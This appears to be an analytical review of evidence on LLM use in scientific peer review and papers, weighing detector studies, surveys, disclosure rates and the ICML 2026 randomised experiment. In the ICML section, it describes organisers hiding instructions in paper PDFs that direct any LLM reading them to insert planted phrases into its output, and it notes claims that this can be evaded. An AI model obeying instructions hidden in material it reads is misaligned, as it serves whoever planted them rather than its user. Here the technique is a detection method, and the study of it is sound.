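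At least one review was flagged for 49.4% of submissions. This is close to the figure of about 52% expected if flagged reviews were spread randomly, given that papers averaged 3.8 reviews each and 17.4% of reviews were flagged.

The 15.8% covers a wide range of uses, because the rule also counts reviews that GPTZero classifies as a mixture of human and LLM text. In Saha and colleagues' later tests, GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of LLM-polished reviews as human. If the 2024 version behaved similarly, many of the flagged reviewers had written their own reviews and had an LLM improve the English. Russo Latona and colleagues' estimate fell to just over 7% under a much stricter rule, which required the probability of a human author to be below 5%.

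### Reviews from 2024 and 2025

In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained one detector for ICLR reviews and another for *Nature Communications* reviews. They used human reviews from 2021 and reviews that a DeepSeek model wrote about the same kind of papers. They then ran both detectors, without retraining, on samples of later reviews.

| Year | ICLR reviews flagged | *Nature Communications* reviews flagged |
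|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 of 1,937 (0.1%) | 0 of 348 (0%) |
| 2023 | 0 of 1,887 (0%) | 1 of 287 (0.3%) |
| 2024 | 133 of 1,818 (7.3%) | 8 of 460 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 392 of 1,961 (20.0%) | 50 of 406 (12.3%) |

The ICLR figure for 2024 is close to Russo Latona and colleagues' strict estimate. The two columns cover different months. Reviewers for ICLR 2025 wrote in late 2024, while the last figure for *Nature Communications* covers all of 2025, so the journal lagged the conference by more than it appears to in the table. The journal sample is also small, and the 12.3% has a margin of error of at least three percentage points.

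The journal's results are consistent with those of Liang and colleagues, who did not find LLM text in the Nature portfolio's reviews. Their study ended before 2024, and Shen and Wang's detector also found almost nothing in reviews from that period. The largest increase came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024.

The detectors flagged almost no reviews from 2022 and 2023, which shows that they rarely mistook human reviews for LLM text. Their sensitivity is less certain. They correctly classified every review in a test on 2021 data, but the LLM reviews in that test came from the same model and prompt as the training examples. Reviewers probably used ChatGPT more than DeepSeek, and detectors can fail on LLMs they were not trained on. Shen and Wang therefore think their figures estimate how many reviews LLMs wrote with little human editing, and probably underestimate AI assistance in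 general.

Sharma and colleagues applied the mixture model to individual documents and found that 26.7% of ICLR 2025 reviews had an estimated LLM share above 15%. About 49% of the metareviews, in which a senior researcher called an area chair sums up the reviews and recommends a decision, were also above 15%. These counts are less reliable than an estimate for a whole corpus because a review contains only a few dozen sentences, so chance variation in a handful of words can move it across the 15% threshold.

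### Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026

In November 2025 several researchers became suspicious of the reviews of their ICLR submissions because the reviews were oddly verbose and asked for non-standard statistical analyses. One of them, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference for AI-generated text. Pangram Labs took up the offer and screened 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarises a report in *Nature*.

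*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports how Pangram classified the reviews with EditLens, its model for grading the amount of AI editing. EditLens has five labels, from "fully human-written" to "fully AI-generated". It labeled 15,899 reviews (21%) "fully AI-generated" and gave more than half of all reviews one of the four labels that indicate some AI involvement.

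As a control, the company ran EditLens on reviews from 2022. It labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. ICLR alone had about 13,000 reviews that year. With no reviews out of 13,000 wrongly labelled fully AI-generated, the true rate of that error could still be up to 0.02%, which would account for only about 17 of the 15,899 flags. Unless EditLens was trained on those 2022 reviews, false alarms on purely human reviews cannot explain the 21%.

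For submissions, Pangram used an older classifier that reports the share of a paper's segments it flags as AI-generated. Pangram found that 61% of submissions were mostly human-written and 9% had more than half of their text flagged. Several hundred were fully AI-generated, although the organisers had already removed some others before the analysis.

The two results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that reviewers relied on LLMs far more than authors did. An LLM can write an entire 350-word review in one step, but a paper counts as fully AI-generated only if every section is. If an author had an LLM write the introduction and discussion, the paper could still be classified as mostly human.

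### Polished reviews

The 2022 control is also limited because it contains human reviews but none that an LLM had polished, a use that ICLR's rules allowed. Saha and colleagues built a dataset to test such cases, and object that the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

They began with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs produce versions with different amounts of human input. They then added versions that a commercial tool had reworded to evade detectors, bringing the dataset to 50,156 reviews. The table shows how often Pangram 3.0, the commercial version of EditLens, labelled each kind of review "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used five LLMs and several prompts.

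| How the review came about | Labelled "AI" by Pangram |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it without an LLM | 0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM improved grammar, flow and clarity | 3.1% |
| An LLM expanded a person's key points, with the paper at hand | 92.6% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% |
| An LLM wrote it from the same material plus general advice on reviewing | 99.3% |

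Overall, Pangram flagged 98.3% of the reviews that LLMs wrote without human input and 3.1% of those that LLMs polished. The rate for polished reviews varied by LLM, from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.5% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Pangram's 3.1% error rate on LLM-polished reviews has little effect on the 21% estimate. If 40% of the ICLR reviews were written by humans and polished by an LLM, Pangram would mislabel 0.40 × 3.1%, or 1.2% of all reviews, as fully AI-generated. Subtracting these lowers the estimate to 19.8%, and correcting for the 1.7% of generated reviews that Pangram misses raises it to 20.1%. Even if an LLM had polished every review that it did not generate, the corrected estimate would be 18.8%.

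The same error is serious for the reviewers it affects. In this example, Pangram would wrongly label about 940 polished reviews as fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues conclude from such numbers that conferences cannot enforce a rule that permits polishing but forbids generation.

ICLR was more cautious when it screened the reviews itself. It ran two detectors and told area chairs only about reviews that both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs treated the flag as one sign of a possibly poor review, not as proof of misconduct. ICLR said it did not want to penalise reviewers who had made sound judgements but used an LLM to help with the writing.

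The correction is larger if people polish carelessly. Saha and colleagues' 3.1% applies to prompts that told the LLM to preserve the content and did not include the paper. They also discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. When a reviewer attaches the paper, leaves out the instruction to preserve the content or sets a generous word limit, the LLM often adds new points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". If all of the hypothetical 40% had worked this way, the 21% would fall to about 13%. But these reviews are not purely polished, because they contain comments the reviewer did not write.

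Light polishing has the opposite effect on the other headline figure, "more than half". Pangram 3.0 labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human. If the version that Emi used did so at a similar rate, "more than half" is too low as an estimate of reviews in which an LLM had any part.

### Reviews expanded from notes

The larger uncertainty about the 21% is how many of those reviews came from reviewers who read the paper, wrote down their main points and asked an LLM to turn them into a review. Pangram labelled 92.6% of such reviews "AI" in the harder test and 100% in an easier one with two older LLMs. It is almost as likely to flag these reviews as it is to flag reviews with no human input, so its count cannot distinguish between the two.

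With the same 40% of polished reviews, the share that an LLM wrote without human input depends almost entirely on how many reviewers worked from notes:

| Expanded from a person's notes | Written without human input | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 5% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 20.7% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 21.3% |

Pangram would flag 21% of the reviews under all four combinations. Its result is therefore good evidence that an LLM supplied most of the wording in about a fifth of the reviews, but much weaker evidence of how many reviewers let an LLM judge the paper.

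Expanding notes into a review would still break most rules that allow only polishing. In Saha and colleagues' dataset, the key points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679, so the LLM had to add a lot of material, though it could draw on the paper. If a reviewer wrote detailed notes, the LLM might have less to invent. The researchers also used an LLM to extract the notes from finished reviews, and real notes may look different.

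Gusev's study provides indirect evidence that LLMs supply some of the criticisms as well as the wording. It used an LLM to list the problems raised in each review and to match those that appeared in several reviews of the same paper. Gusev calculates the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the review that raises fewer. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, their overlap is one-fifth.

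For ICLR 2026 and 2027, criticisms in two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more when a detector had flagged both reviews as AI-written than when it had flagged neither. To test whether shared phrasing made criticisms easier to match, Gusev had LLMs rewrite old human reviews from outlines of their points, which raised the overlap by only 0.9 points. The 4.5-point gap would be hard to explain if reviewers had used LLMs only to word their own points.

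Alternatively, people who use LLMs might have raised more obvious criticisms anyway. Gusev partly tested this by checking whether the pre-ChatGPT reviews with the most LLM-like style overlapped more than other reviews. They did not, apart from a negligible 0.2 points in 2023. This makes a link between style and obvious criticisms unlikely, but the reviewers who wrote in that style before ChatGPT may not be the ones who later adopted LLMs.

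### Newer figures from two detectors

Gusev's detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, are free to download. Gusev set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of 110,080 reviews from before 2023. The results for later reviews are very different.

| Reviews | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
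| NeurIPS 2025 | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| PLOS journals, 2024–2026 | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| F1000Research and related platforms, 2024–2026 | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| Copernicus journals (mainly geoscience), 2024–2026 | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| *BMC Medicine*, 2024–2025 | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| SciPost (mainly physics), 2024–2026 | 11.5% | 3.1% |

The journal rows show that AI-assisted reviews have spread beyond computer science. MELD also flagged 35.5% of the ICML 2025 reviews, although the conference had banned LLMs.

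Depending on the detector, LLM use in ICLR reviews appears to have either more than tripled since 2025 or hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from how the detectors classify human reviews that an LLM has polished. MELD flagged 39.5% of these reviews, and GigaCheck only 7.7%. On reviews that an LLM had rewritten from an outline, MELD flagged 99.2% and GigaCheck 92.1%. If more of a conference's reviewers polished their text with an LLM, its MELD figure would therefore rise much faster than its GigaCheck figure.

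Polishing alone cannot explain the gap between the shares of reviews that MELD (62.7%) and GigaCheck (16.8%) flagged for 2027. If an LLM had either polished or rewritten every review, about 39% would have to be rewritten to produce MELD's figure. GigaCheck would then flag 92.1% of the rewritten reviews and 7.7% of the polished ones, or about 40% of the total. If some reviews contained no LLM text, GigaCheck's expected figure would be even higher.

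At least one detector must therefore behave differently on real reviews than in these tests. GigaCheck may miss text from some of the LLMs that reviewers use. It caught only 65.6% of the reviews that an earlier set of five LLMs wrote from the paper alone, but 99% of the reviews from two current LLMs. MELD may flag too many human reviews. Its developers trained it on peer reviews from sources they do not name. If these included the old reviews that Gusev used to set the threshold, MELD's low false-positive rate on them would not carry over to new reviews.

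The 16.8% is safer to treat as a minimum for AI assistance at ICLR 2027, while the 62.7% may or may not be close to the true figure. Pangram found that more than half of ICLR 2026 reviews involved AI, which is closer to MELD's result and makes a large increase since 2025 more likely than no change.

### Scores and length

Emi reports that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi argues that the average score would be the same with and without AI if reviewers had used it only to rephrase their own opinions, and concludes that they must have been outsourcing their judgement. This argument assumes that the reviewers who used AI would otherwise have scored like everyone else, and that they were reviewing equally good papers.

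Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers. Russo Latona and colleagues did this for ICLR 2024, where scores run from 1 to 10, and found that scores in flagged reviews were 0.14 points higher on average. When a flagged and an unflagged review of the same paper had different scores, the flagged review had the higher score 53.4% of the time.

Differences between reviewers remain, because the reviewers decided for themselves whether to use an LLM. Suppose that inexperienced reviewers give an average score of 5.4 and experienced ones 5.0, whether or not they use an LLM. If inexperienced reviewers write 60% of the flagged reviews but only 25% of the others, the flagged reviews average 5.24 and the others 5.10, a gap of 0.14 points even though LLM use did not affect the scores.

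LLM users seem to differ from other reviewers. Liang and colleagues' estimates were higher for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline, for reviewers who reported low confidence in their assessment, and for reviewers who took less part in the later discussion with authors. A hurried or unsure reviewer might well avoid a harsh score for reasons unrelated to the LLM.

Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews gave scores 0.24 points higher than human reviews within ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025 that were not themselves classified as LLM-assisted. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for weak papers, those that another human reviewer had scored 3 or less, and disappeared for good papers.

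They also had GPT-4o review papers from ICLR 2025 without human involvement. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, on average 1.6 points more than human reviewers who worked without an LLM. If about one in seven reviewers who used an LLM had copied such a score and the rest had chosen their own, the gap would be about 0.24 points. The observed gap is therefore compatible with a minority letting the LLM choose the score, but also with none doing so.

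Russo Latona and colleagues also asked whether a flagged review helped a paper get accepted. They matched each paper that had exactly one flagged review to a paper on a similar topic that had only human reviews and the same scores except for one. For example, they could match a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and a flagged review of 8 to one with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with a flagged review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the acceptance rate was 73.6% without a flagged review and 4.9 points higher with one.

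Matching makes the papers more alike, but it has the same weakness as the comparison of scores, because a lenient reviewer raises a paper's chances whether or not an LLM is involved. The evidence for the borderline papers is also modest, because they were one of seven score bands the researchers examined, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in 40 comparisons.

Reviewers who choose to use an LLM may differ from those who don't, a problem that random assignment avoids. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing randomly chosen ICML 2026 reviewers limited use of LLMs left scores and decisions almost unchanged and made reviews 5.5–7% longer.

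That experiment supports a causal link between LLM use and review length, which other studies could only suggest. Emi found that AI-generated reviews were longer. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that LLM-assisted reviews were also longer, and that they spent more of their text on summary and less on originality. Their method may have exaggerated the difference in length. They first classed every review as unassisted if it contained no word from a list of terms LLMs favour. A longer review has more chances to contain such a word, so this step would make the assisted reviews longer on average even if LLMs had no effect on length.

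## Evidence that does not rest on writing style

Word counts, mixture models and detectors estimate AI use from a text's wording. Researchers can also ask authors directly, count the papers that declare AI use, or look for mistakes that suggest LLM use. ICML 2026 hid instructions in papers telling LLMs to include identifiable phrases in any review they wrote. The conference also surveyed its reviewers, and researchers ran a detector on some of the reviews, so several methods can be compared for the same conference.

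### Surveys

Gray collected the results of several surveys of researchers, and Holzwarth and colleagues added a more recent one by Wiley.

| Survey | Use of LLMs that researchers reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Help with writing manuscripts | 25–30% |
| Early 2024 | Rewriting, summarising or drafting text, at least "frequently" | 9% |
| Early 2024 (same survey) | Editing their writing | 25% |
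| Early 2024, 20 countries | Proofreading drafts | 13% |
| Early 2024, 20 countries | Writing first drafts | 12.5% |
| Springer Nature, 2025 | Editing | 28% |
| Springer Nature, 2025 | Generating drafts | 8% |
| Wiley, early 2025 | Proofreading and preparing a paper for publication | 38% |
| Wiley, mid-2025 | Help with writing | Over 70% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. One of the early 2024 surveys found 9% or 25%, depending on the task and on whether occasional use counted. Wiley's figure almost doubled within months. Some of that increase may reflect real growth in use, but "help with writing" also covers more than proofreading.

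The survey results vary enough to support very different estimates. Gray considers the surveys consistent with LLM involvement in slightly more than 10% of papers from 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues cite surveys to support their estimate of 77% for biomedical papers from 2025.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 researchers use LLMs for writing. If 30% of the users respond to a survey about AI but only 15% of the others do, there are 120 responses from users and 90 from non-users, so the estimate is 57% instead of 40%. If a quarter of the responding users then deny using LLMs, the estimate falls to 43%, which is close to the true figure only because two large errors mostly cancel.

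Holzwarth and colleagues point out that a survey about specific tasks can miss others, which, like such denials, would make its result too low. It is just as plausible that enthusiasts are more likely to respond, which would make the result too high. A published percentage does not show which error was larger.

Usage logs don't depend on scientists' memory or honesty. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. All three researchers are affiliated with OpenAI. Everyone in the sample had signed up for ChatGPT, so the logs cannot show what share of scientists use LLMs. They also don't show how much of ChatGPT's text ended up in papers.

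### Disclosure statements

Most academic publishers allow LLMs but require authors to disclose their use, often with an exception for copy-editing. Gray searched Web of Science, a database of journal articles, for such disclosures and found 1,551 among about 2.6 million articles from 2024, or 0.06%. If 10% of those articles involved LLMs, as Gray estimates, about 260,000 may have needed a disclosure, but only about one in 170 of them had one.

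In the Springer Nature survey, researchers said they had left about half of their LLM use undisclosed, which implies they had disclosed the other half. Half of 260,000 is 130,000, more than 80 times what Gray found. The database may not record some disclosures that appear in papers, but it would have to miss nearly all of them to explain this gap. More likely, many respondents were less open in their papers than in the survey, or had told an editor without putting a statement in the article.

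Researchers at Peking University reached a similar result by reading full texts. They found explicit disclosures of AI use in 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, or 0.1%, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Among papers they suspected of containing AI writing, the disclosure rate was one in 40. The researchers suggest that authors fear the stigma of admitting they used ChatGPT.

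The exception for copy-editing could also explain many of the missing disclosures. The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* reports that the Peking University study's method could not reliably distinguish text polished by AI from text generated by it, so a suspected paper without a disclosure may have followed its journal's rules. The study also found that most suspected papers lacked a disclosure whether or not the journal had a policy.

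Disclosure rates are much higher in some other samples.

| Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| Web of Science articles, 2024 | 0.06% |
| Peking University sample, published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals | 3.3–5.7% of authors |
| Biology preprints | 17% |
| Mathematics preprints, April 2026 | 4% |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | 25% |
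| Preprints in two areas of mathematics, September 2026 | 40% |

The figures for the medical journals come from two research letters summarised in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The biology figure comes from Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* and nearly matches the rate at which biologists acknowledge specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

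#### The jump in mathematics

Abrishami (2026) found that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Of the August preprints, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read every new arXiv submission in classical analysis and in representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026, including papers listed there from other categories. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) sorts the 152 papers by what they state about AI.

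| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

These statements reveal AI use that does not show in a paper's style, such as getting the idea for a proof from an LLM. In the mixture-model study by Liang and colleagues, mathematics had some of the lowest estimates of LLM text, though those figures are two years older than De Bie's.

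Disclosed uses also differ between fields. In De Bie's sample, 53 of the 61 papers that disclosed AI use had used it for the mathematics. For submissions to JAMA Network journals, Awesome Capital reports that the most common disclosed use was correcting or refining language, at 68%.

Gray suspects that authors are more willing to disclose minor uses than major ones. In an earlier study, about 80% of disclosures mentioned proofreading or editing and 3.5% mentioned generating text, a ratio of 23 to one. In the Springer Nature survey, 28% of researchers reported using an LLM to edit and 8% to generate drafts, a ratio of 3.5 to one. The comparison is rough because the survey counted people, while the disclosures came from a small sample of papers. Telescoper, an astronomy journal editor, also has the impression that authors who declare LLM use understate how much they used it.

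#### What silence means

A missing statement is hard to interpret. The true share of papers involving AI in De Bie's sample was 40% if none of the 85 papers without a statement involved it, and 96% if all of them did. Among the 67 papers with a statement, 61 (91%) involved AI, but 91% is no better as an estimate, because authors who did not use AI seldom think to mention it.

The increase from 4% to 25% in mathematics is ambiguous for the same reason. Mathematicians may have used AI much more in August than in April, or they may have become more willing to report it. Both probably happened, but counts of statements cannot show how much each contributed.

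Asking authors directly reduces this problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, describes adding an AI-use statement to a paper because the *Journal of Econometrics* requires one and provides a template. Gray wants every journal to require a statement even from authors who used no AI tools, because people who would leave out a disclosure may be unwilling to deny AI use in writing. De Bie reports that Springer plans to require AI statements with all new submissions to at least one mathematics journal by the end of 2026. A rise in disclosures after such a change would partly reflect the new rule.

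### Leftover phrases and invented references

Some authors disclose AI use by accident. If a paper contains a chatbot's offer to revise a summary it wrote, the text almost certainly came from the chatbot.

arXiv now penalises authors for such mistakes. It bans them for one year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. After that, their papers must first pass peer review elsewhere. FlowingData (2026) quotes arXiv's examples, which include invented references and a note telling the author to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments". According to CERN Courier, arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm and also accepts complaints from readers.

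Invented references are slightly weaker evidence than leftover phrases, because people also garble citations or copy wrong ones from other papers. Even if an LLM supplied the reference, the author may have written all of the prose.

Both signs are nearly useless for estimating prevalence, since careful authors remove them. Suppose that 1% of papers contain an invented reference and that authors who don't use AI never produce one. If 2% of AI-assisted papers contain one, half of all papers are AI-assisted. If 5% do, a fifth of all papers are. A researcher would have to know how often LLM users leave invented references in their papers, which depends on the tools they use and how well they check.

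Holzwarth and colleagues cite studies by Topaz and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that invented citations have become more common. Such an increase could mean that more authors use LLMs, that more of them let an LLM find the literature, or that they check their references less. The number of invented citations could also fall while LLM use grows, if newer tools look up references instead of making them up.

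### The experiment at ICML 2026

After its 2025 ban, ICML tried two rules for reviewers in 2026. Kim and colleagues describe what each allowed for the conference's main track:

- **The ban:** Reviewers could not use LLMs at any stage. The only exception was inadvertent use through tools such as web search and grammar checkers.
- **Limited use:** Reviewers could use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could not ask it to judge the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or write it.

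For 29.4% of the papers, the authors insisted on the ban. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred limited use and 49.9% accepted either. From the reviewers who accepted either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed limited use, the researchers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use.

#### Phrases hidden in the papers

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs they gave reviewers. The instructions told any LLM given the PDF to include two particular phrases in its output. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, searched the reviews for them, and checked each match by hand.

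A human reviewer is extremely unlikely to use both phrases by chance. If a review happens to contain eight phrases from the list, the chance that both planted phrases are among them is 8/170,000 × 7/169,999, or about one in 500 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 10,000, the same figure the organisers gave.

Both phrases appeared in about 1.5% of these reviews. The reviewers caught included 398 who had to review because they had submitted papers themselves, and the conference rejected 497 of their submissions.

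#### Results from three methods

The researchers also ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomly assigned group. In July 2026, after the conference had announced its decisions, they invited reviewers to take an anonymous survey.

| Measure | Under the ban | Limited use allowed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 | 2.9% of about 34,000 | 1.4 points |
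| Reviews that Pangram labelled human-written | 48.2% of 500 | 35.4% of 500 | 12.8 points |
| Reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% of 500 | 64.6% of 500 | 12.8 points |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% of 732 | 91.5% of 425 | 69.0 points |

Only the Pangram figures come from randomly assigned reviewers. The phrase test and the survey also cover reviewers who had chosen their rule.

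#### Why the planted phrases give a minimum

A planted phrase reaches a review only if the reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM, the LLM follows the hidden instruction, and the reviewer submits the resulting text without removing the phrase. The test misses reviewers who ask an LLM to polish their own draft without uploading the paper, and those who have it summarise the paper and then write the review themselves. Several survey respondents called the method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer LLMs could get around it.

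The test misses most LLM use. Under the limited-use rule, 91.5% of the reviewers who answered the survey said they had used an LLM, but only 2.9% of reviews contained the phrases, about one for every 32 users. If the test were equally sensitive under the ban, the 1.5% it found there would mean that about 47% of reviewers used an LLM.

That calculation is too unreliable to use as an estimate. It compares reviews with reviewers, and people who break a ban may use LLMs differently from people who are allowed to use them. Rule-breakers might more often have an LLM write the whole review, which would make the test more sensitive, or they might take more care to delete odd phrases.

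#### What random assignment adds

Pangram labelled 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had preferred the ban and received it, compared with 29.0% among those who had preferred limited use and received it. The 30-point gap reflects both the effect of the rule and differences between the two groups of reviewers.

The randomly assigned groups differed by 12.8 points, with a margin of error of about six points. This is good evidence that the ban reduced the amount of LLM text. It also supports Pangram as a measure, because a detector that merely reacted to the stock phrases of peer review would have flagged about the same number of reviews in both groups.

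The comparison says less about the level of LLM use. As in the earlier correction for detectors, let s be Pangram's sensitivity and e its false-positive rate, here counting any label other than "human-written". If t₁ is the share of reviews with LLM use under the ban and t₂ the share under the limited-use rule, then:

difference in flagged shares = (t₂ − t₁) × (s − e)

A 12.8-point difference in the share of reviews flagged would mean that the rule changed LLM use by 12.8 points if the detector were perfect, but by 25.6 points if it flagged only half of the reviews with LLM use and no others.

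The equation can also be used to test whether the survey fits the Pangram results. If the survey's figures held for the randomly assigned reviewers, t₂ − t₁ would be 0.69, and s − e would be 0.128 / 0.69, or about 0.19. For Pangram to flag 51.8% of the reviews under the ban when only 22.5% of reviewers there used an LLM, e would have to be about 48%, meaning that Pangram misclassified nearly half of all reviews written without an LLM. But when Emi ran Pangram on reviews from 2022, it labeled little more than one in 1,000 as having any AI involvement. The survey's figures are therefore very unlikely to be accurate for the randomly assigned reviewers.

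A modest change in LLM use also limits what the experiment can show about scores. The near-zero difference in scores between the randomly assigned groups has a margin of error of about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. If the rule changed LLM use in only 12.8% of reviews, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 0.55 points in those reviews (0.07 / 0.128). This maximum is lower if the rule changed use in more reviews than Pangram could detect.

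#### Why the survey and Pangram disagree about the ban

Under the ban, the share of reviews that Pangram flagged was more than twice the share of reviewers who reported using an LLM in the survey. The survey asked about use at any point in the process, which should have made its figure higher than a count of individual reviews.

The two methods covered different people, but this explains little of the gap. Even among reviewers who had preferred the ban and were assigned to it, Pangram flagged 41% of reviews.

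Kim and colleagues also excluded from the survey the 1–2% of reviewers the conference had caught breaking its LLM rules. Including them would raise the 22.5% to about 25% at most.

Some respondents may have hidden which rule applied to them. Another 154 reviewers were unsure of their rule or did not state it, and based on the published totals, about 108 of them had used an LLM. Even if all 154 had been under the ban, only 31% of reviewers under the ban would have used an LLM.

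Non-response could have had a much larger effect, because only about 7% of reviewers took part. A true share of 51.8% under the ban would produce the survey's 22.5% if LLM users were about a quarter as likely to respond as other reviewers. It would also do so if both groups were equally likely to respond but more than half of the users gave a false answer. A smaller difference in response rates combined with fewer false answers could produce the same result. The survey was anonymous, but reviewers had reason to be cautious because the conference had already rejected hundreds of papers for breaking the same ban.

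Pangram's figure may also overstate deliberate rule-breaking. The ban excused inadvertent LLM use through grammar checkers, and some grammar checkers now rewrite sentences with an LLM. A reviewer could accept such suggestions, truthfully report not having used an LLM, and still have the review labeled "mixed".

The 22.5% is best treated as a minimum, since few people would falsely admit to breaking the rule. Pangram's 51.8% is probably closer to the share of reviews containing LLM text, and is similar to the company's finding that more than half of ICLR 2026 reviews involved AI. The share of reviewers who knowingly broke the ban is probably between 22.5% and 51.8%.

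#### Why they disagree about limited use

Where reviewers were allowed to use LLMs, the survey figure was higher, at 91.5% compared with 64.6%. This is expected, because much of the permitted use leaves little or no trace. Among all the reviewers who reported using an LLM, 66.5% had used it to understand the paper and 73.8% to edit or polish their own text. In Saha and colleagues' tests, Pangram labelled about three-quarters of polished reviews as human. The survey also counts reviewers as users if they used an LLM for only one of several reviews.

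These reviewers had little reason to deny LLM use as such, but the 91.5% may be too high for the whole group if people who like LLMs were more willing to answer. The figure also includes many reviewers who had asked for the limited-use rule, so the 69-point difference between the survey groups overstates the rule's effect.

The survey provides evidence of what reviewers used LLMs for, which detectors cannot determine. Among reviewers under the limited-use rule, 22.8% reported expanding notes or bullet points into full text, which the rule did not mention. Drafting an outline or parts of the review was against the rule, but 16.2% reported it. Another 24.2% reported using an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers could choose several answers, and 36.5% chose at least one forbidden use. Reviewers had more reason to hide forbidden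 uses than to hide expanding notes, so the figures for forbidden uses are more likely to be too low.

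## How wording changes over time and differs between languages and fields

Word counts and mixture models compare new papers with word frequencies from older papers or from one LLM's text. Their estimates become inaccurate if people or LLMs have since changed how they write, or if the new papers come from authors or fields with different writing habits.

Suppose half of all papers are AI-assisted, and a marker word appears in 5% of human papers and 30% of assisted ones. The word then appears in 17.5% of all papers, and the formula (q − p) / (r − p) correctly gives 50%. The table shows what a researcher still using the old rates of 5% and 30% would report if writing habits changed but the share of assisted papers stayed at 50%.

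| Change | Word in human papers | Word in assisted papers | Word in all papers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 50% |
| LLM users delete the word, or a new LLM uses it less | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| A new LLM uses it more | 5% | 45% | 25% | 80% |
| Human authors pick it up | 8% | 30% | 19% | 56% |
| Human authors avoid it | 2% | 30% | 16% | 44% |

A lower bound withstands changes in LLM text better than a mixture model does, because it replaces r with 1. If LLM users delete the word, the bound falls further below the true share but is still valid. Of the changes in the table, only human authors picking up the word can make the bound too high.

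### Avoiding famous words

The studies of March and April 2024 named words that ChatGPT overused, and researchers discussed them widely on social media. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted such words in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. Use of "delve", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" began to fall around April 2024, while use of "significant" and "additionally" kept rising.

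Geng and Trotta think authors learned which words looked suspicious and removed them. Geng and Trotta had named "significant" in their 2024 paper, but it received far fewer citations than the papers that named "intricate" and "realm". "Significant" is also so common that it would not make a reader suspect an LLM.

Another group attributed the decline of words such as "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. The timing is good evidence that avoidance started the decline, but not that avoidance kept it going. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found that style words in computer science abstracts rose and then fell far more often in 2022–2025 than in earlier periods, and acknowledges that newer LLMs may be part of the reason.

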